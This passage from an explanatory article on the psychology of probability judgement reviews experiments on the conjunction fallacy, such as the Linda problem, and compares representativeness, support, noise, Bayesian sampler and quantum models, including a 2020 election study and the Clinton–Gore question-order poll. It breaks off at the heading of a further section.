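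Tversky and Kahneman added the phrase "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to rule out this reading. The error rate on the same rating scale fell from 82 to 57 per cent, so the implicature may explain some of the errors, but most people still made one. It explains the doctors' errors less well, since 60 of the 62 asked said they had taken each symptom to be one of those the patient had, not the only one. Later experimenters listed "bank teller and not a feminist", or its equivalent in other stories, as a separate option, which leaves participants little reason to read "not a feminist" into "bank teller". Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) review such studies in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* and conclude that the fallacy usually persists.

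The word "probability" is ambiguous too. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word, as used in the Linda problem, to someone who didn't know it. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that a non-mathematical reading is sensible, because listeners expect speakers to say only what is relevant, and Linda's life story is irrelevant if the question is only about sets. In another experiment, they gave people a use for the story by first asking how typical Linda was of each group. The error rate on the probability question that followed was 59 per cent, compared with 88 per cent without the typicality question.

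Asking "how many?" instead of "how probable?" has a larger effect. Tversky and Kahneman had already noticed this with a question about a health survey. When they asked what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of participants gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent did. Tversky and Kahneman thought that mentioning a definite number of people helped participants to picture one group inside the other.

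Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested this explanation against their own by varying the word "probability" and the number of women separately. In one version, students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, feminists or both, and 13 per cent broke the rule. Describing a single woman instead of 200 raised this only to 16 per cent. But when they kept the 200 women and asked for the "probability" that one of them, picked at random, was a bank teller, 67 per cent broke it. The word therefore matters more than the number, although each group had only about 25 people.

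However, people also make the error when nobody mentions probability. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence came up during 20 rolls. Most people (65 per cent when the money was real and 62 per cent when it was imaginary) chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, even though the longer sequence contains the shorter one. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that people may have thought they were betting on the number of reds and greens instead of their order, in which case the longer sequence is the better bet.

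### The adversarial collaboration of 2001

In the frequency experiments above, each person estimated the size of both the single group and the combined one, so they could notice that the single group contained the combined one. Kahneman and Tversky later gave the two questions to different people, and the average estimate was again higher for the combined group. Hertwig attributed this to the phrase "bank tellers and active feminists", which can mean everyone who is one or the other, just as "fruits and vegetables" does. He and Kahneman agreed to run joint experiments to settle their disagreement, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter.

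*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) compared "bank tellers and feminists" with "bank tellers and are feminists", in which "and" is hard to read as "or". Hertwig predicted that the second phrase would remove the conjunction effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. A second story described James, a rebellious traveller from a family of artists, and the questions about him concerned Republicans and artists. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda or James belonged to one of the groups. Some also made estimates for unrelated "filler" groups, such as high-school teachers.

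The table gives the average estimates. The last column comes from *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), who repeated the design without fillers with 1,032 participants and published their plan in advance.

| Group estimated | One filler | No filler | Five fillers | No filler, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
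| Linda: "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Linda: "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| James: "and" | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| James: "and are" | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 15.6 |

In 2001, the two phrases gave similar results when there were fillers, as Kahneman expected, but without fillers the effect appeared with "and" but not with "and are", as Hertwig expected. Kahneman suggested that people think more carefully about the wording of a question when they see only one. Hertwig pointed out that the five fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers while barely changing the one for "and are", so an experimenter could produce or remove the effect by choosing different fillers.

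The 2021 results suggest that there was little to explain, because with no fillers and about 250 people per group instead of 96, "and are" produced as large an effect for Linda as "and" did. So the ambiguity of "and" does not account for the Linda effect. But the James story produced no effect, which is a problem for the view that the fallacy is a general feature of human judgement. Chandrashekar and colleagues think that James may be a weaker stereotype. Participants thought that 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists, but only 36 of 100 people like James were artists.

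### Resemblance, averaging and support

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation is representativeness, or judging likelihood by similarity. Linda fits the typical bank teller poorly and the typical feminist bank teller better. To test this explanation, they asked a separate group of 88 students to rank the eight statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class. Of these students, 85 per cent placed "feminist bank teller" between "feminist" and "bank teller". The average rankings for resemblance and probability had a correlation of 0.98.

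That is a close match, but resemblance cannot explain every case. In another problem, "Mr. F." is a man picked at random from a health survey, and there is no sketch of him from which to judge resemblance. Even so, 58 per cent of students thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the link between age and heart attacks. Critics object that an explanation that can appeal to resemblance in one case and a causal link in another is too loose to be refuted.

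The averaging account makes a more definite prediction. If people judge "A and B" by averaging the probabilities of A and B, adding a likely claim to an unlikely one will always raise the judged probability. The best test is to keep both probabilities the same and remove the connection between the claims. Tversky and Kahneman did this by asking about two unrelated men, with Mr. F. having had a heart attack and Mr. G. being over 55. The error rate fell from 58 to 29 per cent, whereas averaging predicts no change.

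An average also has to lie between the numbers that go into it, but some judgments of conjunctions fall outside that range. In a problem about a college runner called Peter, 48 per cent of students ranked a fast second half-mile and a mile in under four minutes as more likely than either alone. In 2021 the estimate for Republican artists was slightly below both the estimate for Republicans and the estimate for artists. Averaging may still play a part when people have explicit figures to work with, as Tversky and Kahneman allow.

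In 2013, the psychologists Tentori, Crupi and Russo proposed that people respond to how strongly the story supports the added claim, which is different from how probable the claim is. One simple measure of support is the probability of the claim given the story minus its probability without the story. Almost everyone owns an umbrella, so learning that someone has a degree in violin performance doesn't support the claim that they own one. It strongly supports the claim that they give music lessons, even though they are less likely to give lessons than to own an umbrella.

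In their test, participants read about the violinist and chose the most probable of three descriptions: an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, and an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. If the probability of the added claim caused the fallacy, the umbrella should have attracted more wrong answers, but the music lessons did. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2016) lists support among the promising explanations. This explanation is hard to distinguish from representativeness, since a violinist also resembles a music teacher more than an umbrella owner. Its advantage is that support has a formula and experimenters can measure it.

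The 2021 replication allows a rough check of Tentori, Crupi and Russo's account, because participants also estimated how common each group was in the general population. They thought that 43 per cent of American women were feminists, compared with 58 per cent of people like Linda, a difference of 15 points. For artists, the figures were 17 per cent of American men and 36 per cent of people like James, a difference of 19 points. By this measure, James's story supported "artist" at least as much as Linda's supported "feminist", yet only Linda's produced the fallacy. The check is not decisive, because the account concerns support for "artist" among Republicans, which nobody estimated.

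### Linda as an arrow

*A quantum theoretical explanation for probability judgment errors* (Busemeyer, Franco and colleagues, 2011) proposes that people judge by exact rules of probability, but quantum rather than classical ones. It uses one model to explain the conjunction fallacy and several other errors, including the mistake of judging "A or B" less probable than A. In the model, "Is Linda a feminist?" and "Is Linda a bank teller?" are incompatible questions, so their axes are tilted relative to each other. To judge "feminist and bank teller", a person mentally answers one question and then considers the other. The model assumes that people start with the more likely of the two, here "feminist".

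The two-dimensional version from the jurors' example is enough to show the effect. Suppose that after reading the sketch, a person's state vector has the coordinates 0.987 on "feminist" and −0.1564 on "not feminist", so it points 9 degrees to one side of the "feminist" axis. Let the "bank teller" axis lie 72 degrees to the other side of the "feminist" axis, so its coordinates are 0.309 (the cosine of 72 degrees) and 0.951 (the sine).

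The probability of "feminist" is 0.987² = 0.974.

For "bank teller" alone, the projection is

0.987 × 0.309 + (−0.1564) × 0.951 = 0.305 − 0.149 = 0.156,

and its square is 0.024.

For "feminist, then bank teller", the state vector first moves onto the "feminist" axis, with probability 0.974. From there the probability of "bank teller" is 0.309² = 0.0955. The probability of the sequence is 0.974 × 0.0955 = 0.093, almost four times the probability of "bank teller" alone.

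The fallacy arises because the state vector starts 81 degrees from "bank teller" but is only 72 degrees away once the person has thought of Linda as a feminist. Her being a bank teller is still unlikely, but easier to imagine than before. The route through "feminist" has probability 0.093 and the route through "not feminist" has 0.022. These would add up to 0.115, but when nobody raises the question of feminism, an interference term of −0.091 reduces the total to 0.024.

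The result depends on the signs and on the order. With +0.1564 in place of −0.1564, "bank teller" alone would have a probability of 0.206 and there would be no fallacy. If the person considered "bank teller" first, the probability of the conjunction would be 0.024 × 0.0955 = 0.002, and it can never exceed that of "bank teller" in that order. The model therefore explains the fallacy only if people consider "feminist" first, even though the original statement mentions the bank first. The model also cannot make the conjunction more probable than "feminist", so double fallacies like the one about Peter the runner need a different explanation.

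### Tests of the quantum account

A model that derives the fallacy from the order of two thoughts should also predict how people answer the two questions aloud. In the example, 2.4 per cent of people would call Linda a bank teller if asked that first, and 11.5 per cent would if first asked whether she is a feminist. The 11.5 per cent includes everyone who says "feminist" and then "bank teller", so the increase must be at least as large as the fallacy, however many dimensions the model has.

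Boyer-Kassem and colleagues asked 1,152 French students such pairs of yes-or-no questions, and half the students answered in each order. The seven tasks used the Linda story and three others known to produce the fallacy. The tasks differed in whether students answered on paper or on a computer and whether they were paid.

The flat model predicts that people who say yes to one question will say yes to the other equally often, whichever question comes first. It failed in all seven. Among the unpaid students who read about Linda, 8 per cent of those who had just said "feminist" then said "bank teller" (5 out of 62), but 54 per cent of those who had just said "bank teller" then said "feminist" (7 out of 13). Supporters of the quantum account now treat the flat version as a toy model and prefer models with more dimensions, which do not make this prediction.

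Boyer-Kassem and colleagues therefore also tested for order effects, which every version of the account requires. They found a clear effect in two of seven tasks and a difference reliably below ten percentage points in two others, while the remaining three were inconclusive. They conclude that the quantum account fails, because the fallacy occurs in stories that show no order effect. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. One of the two tasks without a sizeable effect was the story of Mr. F. on a computer, but the same story showed a clear effect on paper. The students also never judged a conjunction, so the claim that these stories produce the fallacy rests on earlier experiments with other people. Finally, an order effect of less than ten percentage points still leaves room for a small fallacy.

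The answers about Linda are more damaging to the model. Among the unpaid students, 7.8 per cent called her a bank teller when that question came first and 7.0 per cent when it came second, so the increase that the model requires did not appear. Only 2.7 per cent said "feminist" and then "bank teller", which is less than 7.8 per cent, so there was no conjunction fallacy. Order did have a large effect on the feminist question, where 33 per cent called her a feminist when it came first and 56 per cent when it came second.

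The same students' answers violated the QQ equality, the prediction that the two answers disagree equally often in both orders. One answer was yes and the other no for 55 per cent of those asked the bank teller question first and 35 per cent of those asked the feminism question first. All quantum models of the type that Busemeyer and colleagues use make this prediction, but the other six tasks gave no clear violation. A defender could object that yes-or-no answers are a poor measure of judged probability, because a person who thinks there is one chance in four that Linda is a bank teller will answer no, but the quantum model treats the judged probability and the probability of answering yes as the same number.

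Yearsley and Trueblood (2018) looked for the conjunction fallacy and order effects in the same people. The Psychonomic Society's *Disentangling our inner Schrödinger* describes their online experiment, in which 1,200 people judged the chances of candidates in the 2016 American primaries. For example, some estimated how likely Donald Trump was to become the Republican candidate if he won Texas, and then again if he also lost Virginia. Others received the news in the opposite order. People thought a candidate's chances were better when the win came last. They also judged the chances of combined events, such as a candidate losing both a state and the nomination, and most committed the fallacy.

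Most participants showed both effects, and almost all of them fell within the range of results that the quantum model can produce. Neither finding is strong evidence for the model. If 90 per cent of people show one effect and 90 per cent show the other, at least 80 per cent must show both, even if the effects are unrelated. The range covers every setting of the model's parameters, so falling inside it is a weak test unless the range is narrow. The order effect also differed from the one Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested. It concerned the order of two pieces of news, and people may give more weight to whatever they heard last.

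Huang and colleagues, who include two of the 2011 model's creators, still think that quantum rules explain more of these errors with fewer assumptions than the alternatives do. They consider representativeness compatible with the quantum model, because a projection in that model works much like a judgement of similarity. But they accept that the 2011 model dealt only with the probabilities in a person's mind, not with how people turn them into answers, and that some findings can't be explained by any existing quantum or Bayesian model. The main classical rival adds random noise to ordinary probability. *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, by Costello, Watts and Fisher, reports four experiments comparing it with the 2011 model. Huang and colleagues' replacement for the 2011 model, the Quantum Sequential Sampler, combines quantum and Bayesian reasoning and adds a stage in which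 people sample from their own uncertainty before they respond. This stage might explain why the French students' answers did not follow the 2011 model, but it makes it harder to tell from such answers whether the underlying probabilities are quantum.

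## Noisy or quantum judgement in forecasts of the 2020 US election

Someone who rates "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller" breaks the conjunction rule in their answers, but their beliefs may still obey it. Some psychologists think people hold classical probabilities and report them inaccurately, while others think the underlying probabilities are quantum. Both groups agree that errors occur between a belief and an answer, but they disagree about whether those errors are enough to explain the violations.

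### Probability theory plus noise

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, assume that people judge probabilities by counting memories. To judge how likely rain is, someone recalls a number of days and counts the wet ones. Each time they check a memory, there is a small probability d that they misread it, taking a dry day for a wet one or the reverse. If P is the true share of wet days, they correctly count (1 − d)P and wrongly add d(1 − P), so the average judgement is

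judged probability = (1 − 2d)P + d.

With d = 0.1, a true probability of 0 becomes 0.1, a probability of 1 becomes 0.9, and 0.5 stays the same. The random errors push judgements towards 0.5 because, when an event is rare, there are many more non-events to misread than events. People do avoid extreme probabilities in this way, which psychologists call conservatism.

The formula also applies when people judge the parts of an event separately. It adds d to each judgement, so the judgements for n separate parts add up to (n − 1)d more than the judgement for the whole. But the judgements for an event and its opposite still add up to exactly 1 on average, since (1 − 2d) + 2d = 1. Earlier experiments had found both patterns.

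The noise formula cannot explain every sum that is too large. The olive's weights for the four combinations of "fruits" and "vegetables" added up to 1.86. The formula gives a sum of 1 + 2d, so d would have to be 0.43. No judgement could then fall below 0.43, but two of the four weights were 0.34 and 0.36.

In Costello and Watts's first version, d is the same for every question. The average judgement of "A and B" then never exceeds that of A, and the fallacy comes only from random scatter around the averages. This scatter can reverse the order of two judgements at most half the time, which is well below the fallacy rates for Linda. Costello and Watts replied that experiments with better controls usually find rates between 10 and 50 per cent. Their later paper, *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (2017), deals with events that produce the fallacy in at least 80 per cent of judgements.

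The extended version of the model allows such rates by making d larger for conjunctions, on the grounds that checking two things leaves more room for error. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.05 for "bank teller" and 0.04 for "feminist bank teller", with d = 0.1 for the single event and 0.2 for the conjunction:

bank teller: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.14

feminist bank teller: 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.224

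The beliefs obey the conjunction rule and the average answers break it.

This explanation works only for unlikely events. If the true probabilities are 0.80 for the single event and 0.75 for the conjunction, the same errors give estimates of 0.74 and 0.65, because they lower the conjunction more. But Huang and colleagues point out that people also commit the fallacy when the probabilities are above one half.

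Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, object that the model does not fit more recent experiments on the fallacy. In the violinist example from the last section, noise should cause the most errors when the umbrella is added, because it barely lowers the probability of the description, but adding the music lessons caused more. Costello and Watts published a reply the same year.

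### Sums in which the noise cancels

The more original part of Costello and Watts's work is a test that does not depend on how large the noise is. In classical probability,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

For the jurors, this is 0.60 + 0.58 − 0.54 − 0.64 = 0. If d is the same for all four judgements, it is added twice and subtracted twice, so it cancels. With d = 0.1, the figures become 0.58, 0.564, 0.532 and 0.612, and the sum is still 0. People's answers should therefore satisfy this equation on average even when each answer is biased.

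Costello and Watts tested it on 83 people, who judged the chances of 12 pairs of weather conditions, such as "cloudy" and "cold", on a random day in Ireland. They committed the conjunction fallacy in 49 per cent of cases and the corresponding error for "or" in 51 per cent. Yet the sum averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, and it was no further from zero for people who committed many fallacies than for people who committed few. In a second experiment with 66 students, it averaged −3.9.

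The second experiment also included sums that are 0 in classical probability but should equal d in noisy judgements, such as P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A). Four sums of this kind averaged 25.4, 22.5, 26.5 and 26.2 points, close together as the model predicts. Two other sums should equal 2d, and they averaged 48.7 and 52.7 points. The doubling adds no evidence, because each of these sums is two of the first four added together.

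Averaging produces this cancellation, although Costello and Watts argue that no rule of thumb could, because its biases would have to match by accident. If someone judges both "A and B" and "A or B" to be halfway between the separate probabilities, those two judgements add up to P(A) + P(B), so subtracting them from P(A) + P(B) gives exactly 0.

Their second argument against averaging is that a model combining it with noise predicts fewer fallacies from noisier people, whereas in their data people with a larger d committed more (a correlation of 0.57). However, they calculated each person's d from sums like P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A), which are large when someone rates conjunctions highly compared with single events. Such people will commit more conjunction fallacies whatever the cause, so the correlation partly results from how d was calculated.

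In the extended model, the errors also no longer cancel exactly. If the error is d for single events and a larger d′ for combined ones, the first sum becomes 2(d′ − d)(P(A) + P(B) − 1), which is 0 only when the two probabilities add up to 1. It should be negative for two unlikely events and positive for two likely ones. Later experiments found predictable departures from zero for individual pairs, which supports the larger d′ but weakens the claim that people's answers add up as classical probability requires.

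Costello, Watts and Fisher used such sums to compare the noise model with the 2011 quantum model. Under the quantum model, people's judgements should satisfy certain classical equations. The noise model predicts a particular pattern of departures from those equations, and the judgements showed that pattern. This is evidence against a quantum model in which people report their probabilities without error, but not against one that includes noise.

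### The Bayesian Sampler

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) reaches nearly the same formula without assuming that people misread anything. In its example, a person at a village fair judges their chance of knocking a coconut off a stick with a ball by remembering or imagining a few throws. If they imagine one throw and it succeeds, the success rate in that sample is 100 per cent, but it would be rash to conclude that they can't miss. A sensible person combines a small sample with a prior, a general expectation about probabilities held before seeing any examples.

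In the model, the prior works like β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures added to the sample. If S of the N sampled throws succeed, the judgement is

(S + β) ÷ (N + 2β).

With β = 1, one success in one throw gives 2/3 instead of 1. Averaged over samples, the judgement is

N/(N + 2β) × P + β/(N + 2β),

which is Costello and Watts's formula with d = β/(N + 2β). A larger error for conjunctions becomes a smaller sample, because checking two things in every imagined case takes longer. The numbers in the bank teller example correspond to β = 1 with eight samples for the single event and three for the conjunction.

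Costello and Watts interpret this bias as a fault in memory, whereas Zhu and colleagues interpret it as a reasonable correction that makes each judgement more accurate on average but leaves the judgements inconsistent with each other. How large the correction should be depends on the prior, which Zhu and colleagues estimated as β = 0.27 from how often British texts use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely". With that prior, even a single sample gives d = 0.18, less than the 0.25 that the Irish weather judgements imply if d is the same for every question. Explaining those judgements would require a stronger prior than the one estimated from the texts.

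The two models differ on conditional probabilities. In Costello and Watts's model, people estimate the chance of ice given frost by dividing one noisy count by another. In Zhu and colleagues' model, the Bayesian Sampler, people imagine only frosty days and then judge ice as they would any single event. The models' predictions differ for events that nearly always go together, so Zhu and colleagues asked about "icy" and "frosty" weather, and about "normal" and "typical" weather. The Bayesian Sampler predicted the average judgements better. Which model better fitted the spread of each person's answers depended on how many samples the researchers assumed.

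Both models assume that people draw a fresh sample for each question. If someone used the same sample of imagined women to judge "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller", they could not commit the conjunction fallacy. Huang and colleagues object that throwing away a sample and drawing another is wasteful.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the samples are independent. One memory tends to bring up a similar one, so each sample resembles the last, and the starting point affects the judgement. This could explain why people give different probabilities for "a lawyer" and for "a tax, corporate, patent or other lawyer", since the named examples change the starting point. The new model also covers response times and confidence. Apart from effects of the starting point, its average probability judgements are almost the same as those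 of the earlier model.

### Seventy-eight questions about three states

Huang and colleagues suspected that weather was too easy a subject for the classical models, because people know it well and thinking about cloud seldom changes their view of cold. They chose the 2020 contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump instead, and used two pilot studies to find sets of states that were likely to produce fallacies. Because the states were selected this way, the fallacy rates are weak evidence about political forecasts in general.

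The researchers recruited 1,451 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, shortly before the election. They excluded 289 who failed an attention check, looked like automated accounts or left answers out, which left 1,162. Each person answered questions about one of two sets of states: Ohio, Missouri and Michigan, or Georgia, Montana and Nevada. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to give the probability of 6 single outcomes, such as Biden winning Ohio, and then of 24 conjunctions, 24 disjunctions ("or" questions) and 24 conditionals. Each conjunction and disjunction appeared in both orders.

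The conjunction fallacy appeared in 59.4 per cent of conjunctions. In 22.7 per cent, people judged the conjunction more likely than just one of its two outcomes, and in 36.7 per cent they judged it more likely than both, which is a double fallacy. Disjunctions showed the corresponding error in 53 per cent of cases. In nearly all the tests, the order in which a question named the two outcomes made no reliable difference.

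The 2011 quantum model cannot produce double fallacies. Huang and colleagues say that the noise model can't either, but its formula allows them when both outcomes are unlikely. In the earlier example, if "feminist" had a true probability of 0.06, its average judgement would be 0.148, and the conjunction's average of 0.224 would exceed those of both parts. In closely contested states, however, noise leaves the average judgement of an even chance at 0.5 and cannot raise that of a less likely conjunction above it, so most double fallacies would have to come from random variation in individual judgements.

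More surprisingly, the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite summed to more than 1 in 72.1 per cent of cases, and the average sum was about 1.2. This happened even for single outcomes that people judged in close succession at the start, such as Biden winning Ohio and Trump winning Ohio. The 2011 quantum model, the noise model and the Bayesian Sampler all require an average sum of 1. In the quantum model this follows from Pythagoras's theorem, and in the other two it follows because judgements are pulled towards the middle equally from both sides.

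The wording of the questions may have contributed to these sums. The questions named Trump instead of asking whether Biden would fail to win, and naming an alternative can bring to mind reasons to expect it. Huang and colleagues also suggest that a Trump supporter might expect Biden to win Michigan but be reluctant to give Trump a low probability. Earlier weather studies did not find such sums.

### The Quantum Sequential Sampler

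Huang and colleagues' own model has two stages. The first produces a private probability, and the second turns it into a position on the slider.

The first stage starts with classical probabilities for the three states and for the links between them. It then adds one interference parameter, the same for all pairs of states. This parameter produces conjunction fallacies in the same way as in the 2011 model. When the parameter is zero, the probabilities are classical, so the model can describe people whose judgements fall anywhere between classical and quantum.

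This model assumes that people always start with the likelier outcome, so the order of the words shouldn't matter. The results fit this prediction, but order doesn't matter in a classical conjunction either, so they don't favour one account over the other.

In the second stage, the answer starts somewhere on the scale, usually near no particular extreme, and moves up or down in small random steps. A higher private probability makes upward steps more frequent. A separate bias, b, also favours steps in one direction whatever the question. As a rough approximation, the average answer is

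½ + α(2P − 1) + b,

where α is how strongly the private probability P affects the steps. For an event and its opposite, the α terms cancel and the sum is 1 + 2b. A bias of 0.1 therefore gives the observed 1.2. Nothing in this stage is quantum, since it is an ordinary Markov process over the 101 positions of the slider. The model did not predict sums above 1 in advance either, because b can be negative as easily as positive.

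In this model, too, double fallacies come from the random steps, because the private probabilities cannot produce them. Since 62 per cent of the fallacies in the election data were double, response noise must account for a large share of the fallacies even if the quantum part is correct.

### The model comparison

Huang and colleagues fitted each model separately to each person's 78 answers. They compared the fits by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures misfit and adds about 4.4 points for each adjustable parameter, so lower scores are better. In a harder test, they left out the answers about conjunctions when fitting the models, then used the fitted models to predict those answers. They did the same for disjunctions. The last two columns give the average misfit of these predictions.

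| Model | Parameters | BIC | Predicting conjunctions | Predicting disjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum Sequential Sampler | 10 | 616.5 | 183.8 | 209.6 |
| The same without interference | 9 | 618.3 | 185.8 | 217.0 |
| Bayesian Sampler | 9 | 662.9 | 231.2 | 204.7 |
| Random answers | 0 | 718.4 | – | – |

The Quantum Sequential Sampler fitted 66 per cent of people better than the Bayesian Sampler did. But removing interference makes the model entirely classical and leaves it only 1.8 points behind the full version, so about 96 per cent of the advantage over the Bayesian Sampler comes from the response stage. On Zhu and colleagues' weather data, where the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite summed to about 1, the Bayesian Sampler fitted slightly better, scoring 1,607 against 1,610 (lower is better).

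People differed in ways that the averages don't show. Adding interference significantly improved the fit for 576 of the 1,162 people, whereas about 58 would be expected by chance. Under a much stricter criterion, the improvement was still significant for 95. Huang and colleagues conclude that modelling at least some people's judgements requires quantum probabilities, though they accept that the question isn't settled.

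These counts show that the classical version lacks something, but not that the missing part is quantum. The classical version's response stage treats single outcomes and conjunctions alike, so it omits the larger error for conjunctions that Costello and Watts use to explain the conjunction fallacy. The quantum version's interference parameter also raises estimates for conjunctions relative to those for single outcomes, so it may be capturing the effect of that error. A classical version with one extra parameter for noisier conjunctions would have ten parameters, like the quantum one, and would allow a fairer comparison.

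The Bayesian Sampler was at a similar disadvantage. Its prior adds equal numbers of imaginary successes and failures, which forces the estimates for an event and its opposite to sum to 1. With six samples, three imaginary successes and one imaginary failure, they would sum to 1.2. This lopsided version also has ten parameters. Huang and colleagues included neither rival in their comparison. They did change the Bayesian Sampler in another way. The original gives many slider positions a probability of zero, so in their version people report a random draw from their range of plausible probabilities instead of its average.

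### Careless answers and the slider

The participants earned $2.25 for about 25 minutes of repetitive questions, with one simple attention check halfway through. Someone who placed the slider at random would rate a conjunction above at least one of its two component events about 67 per cent of the time (a fallacy), and above both about 33 per cent of the time (a double fallacy). The observed rates were 59.4 and 36.7 per cent.

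The answers were not simply random. Double fallacies outnumbered single ones, whereas random answers would make them equally common, so something was leading people to rate conjunctions above both of their parts. Most people also used a wide range of the scale, and only 29 used fewer than ten different positions. But an inattentive minority could account for many of the fallacies. Inattention could also explain the sums above 1. Anyone who answered around 60 each time would produce sums of about 1.2 for every pair of opposites, and the observed sums were very uniform.

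The slider always started at 50, which may have kept some answers near the middle. This cannot explain the sums above 1, because a pull towards 50 acts equally on an event and its opposite. It could make fallacies more common, because a small random error can more easily reverse the order of two answers when they are close together. Huang and colleagues counted every reversal as a fallacy, even if the answers differed by only one point.

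Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Those with higher scores committed fewer conjunction fallacies. Huang and colleagues suggest that quantum probabilities may describe quick, intuitive thinking and classical ones slow, deliberate thinking, though they call this speculative. Carelessness would produce the same link, since people who rush the questions probably rush the puzzles too. But careless people's answers should also differ more when the same conjunction comes up in the opposite order, and the size of these differences showed no steady trend with test scores, which counts against carelessness as the whole explanation.

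The answers of the people for whom interference mattered most are also hard to interpret. In the examples Huang and colleagues plotted, these answers were spread almost evenly over the scale, while those of a person with no interference clustered around two values. Quantum reasoning could produce such a spread by moving estimates for conjunctions closer to those for single outcomes, but so could guessing. Repeating the same questions on another day would help to distinguish the two, because a person's answers should follow the same pattern again only if they weren't guessing.

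## The Clinton–Gore poll and the order of questions

In the 2020 election survey, the order of two outcomes within a question made almost no difference, but the order of two separate questions can matter much more. On 6 and 7 September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether they thought the same of Vice President Al Gore. Half heard the Clinton question first, and the rest heard the Gore question first.

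| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton is honest | 50% | 57% |
| Gore is honest | 68% | 60% |

The gap between the two men shrank from 18 points to 3. The pollster David Moore, who analysed the poll in 2002, called this a consistency effect and attributed it to people seeing the two men as similar. With about 500 people in each half of the sample, chance would produce a difference of more than six points about one time in twenty. The change for Clinton is therefore only just outside the usual range of error, and the change for Gore is slightly further outside it.

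Opinions of the two men also changed over time. *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013) notes that Gallup had Clinton at 56 per cent and Gore at 47 per cent on 3 October, and at 62 and 53 per cent on 30 October, and argues that a whole poll can be a random event. But Gallup interviewed both halves of the September sample on the same two days, so changes over time can't explain the difference between the halves.

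A static Bayesian model can't explain the order effect either. In such a model, answering a question about Gore doesn't change people's states of mind, so Clinton should get the same percentage in both halves of the sample, apart from sampling error. In *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, Wang and Busemeyer (2013) consider giving each order its own joint distribution. They object that this only redescribes the results, since two unrelated distributions can fit any poll.

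### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer treat the two questions as incompatible, like the tilted axes in the jurors' example. Their model yields, in a few lines of algebra, an exact prediction about how often a person's two answers disagree.

Let ψ be the state vector, P the projection onto "Clinton is honest", and Q the projection onto "Gore is honest". The projections onto the opposite answers are 1 − P and 1 − Q. Projecting twice onto the same answer has the same effect as projecting once, so PP = P. The probability of saying yes about Clinton and then yes about Gore is the squared length of QPψ, which equals ψ·PQPψ. The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results.

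If the Clinton question comes first, the answers disagree when a person says yes and then no, or no and then yes. The operation for the two cases together is

P(1 − Q)P + (1 − P)Q(1 − P)

= P − PQP + Q − PQ − QP + PQP

= P + Q − PQ − QP.

Swapping P and Q leaves the last line unchanged, so the probability that the two answers disagree is the same in both orders, whatever the direction of the arrow, the tilt of the axes or the number of dimensions. This is called the QQ ("quantum question") equality. It holds for each person, so it also holds for the average of a group, even if everyone has a different arrow.

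The next table gives the shares among the 447 people in the Clinton-first half and the 432 in the Gore-first half who answered yes or no to both questions.

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
| Only Clinton is honest | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
| Only Gore is honest | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| Neither is honest | 0.2886 | 0.2130 |
| The two answers disagree | 0.2214 | 0.2246 |

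Putting Gore first raised the share for "both" by about 7 points and lowered the share for "neither" by almost the same amount, so the share who said yes about one man and no about the other barely changed. The match between the two orders is closer than expected for a sample of this size, where a difference of up to about 5.5 points would still have been consistent with the equality.

The same table rules out the flat model, in which each answer is a single axis. In that model, the chances of switching from yes to no and from no to yes between the questions both depend only on the angle of the tilt, so they must be equal. But 8 per cent of people who had just called Clinton honest said that Gore was not, while 38 per cent of those who had just called Clinton dishonest said that Gore was honest. *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* (2016) reports this failure as a violation of an equation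 that every one-axis model must obey. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2015) derives further tests of the simplest models from the same symmetry.

These tests don't rule out models with more dimensions, but those models predict less. The QQ equality is the only exact constraint that the general quantum model places on the six independent numbers from such a poll. The equality doesn't predict whether Clinton will gain or lose when the question about him comes second, or by how much.

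### Tests on 72 datasets

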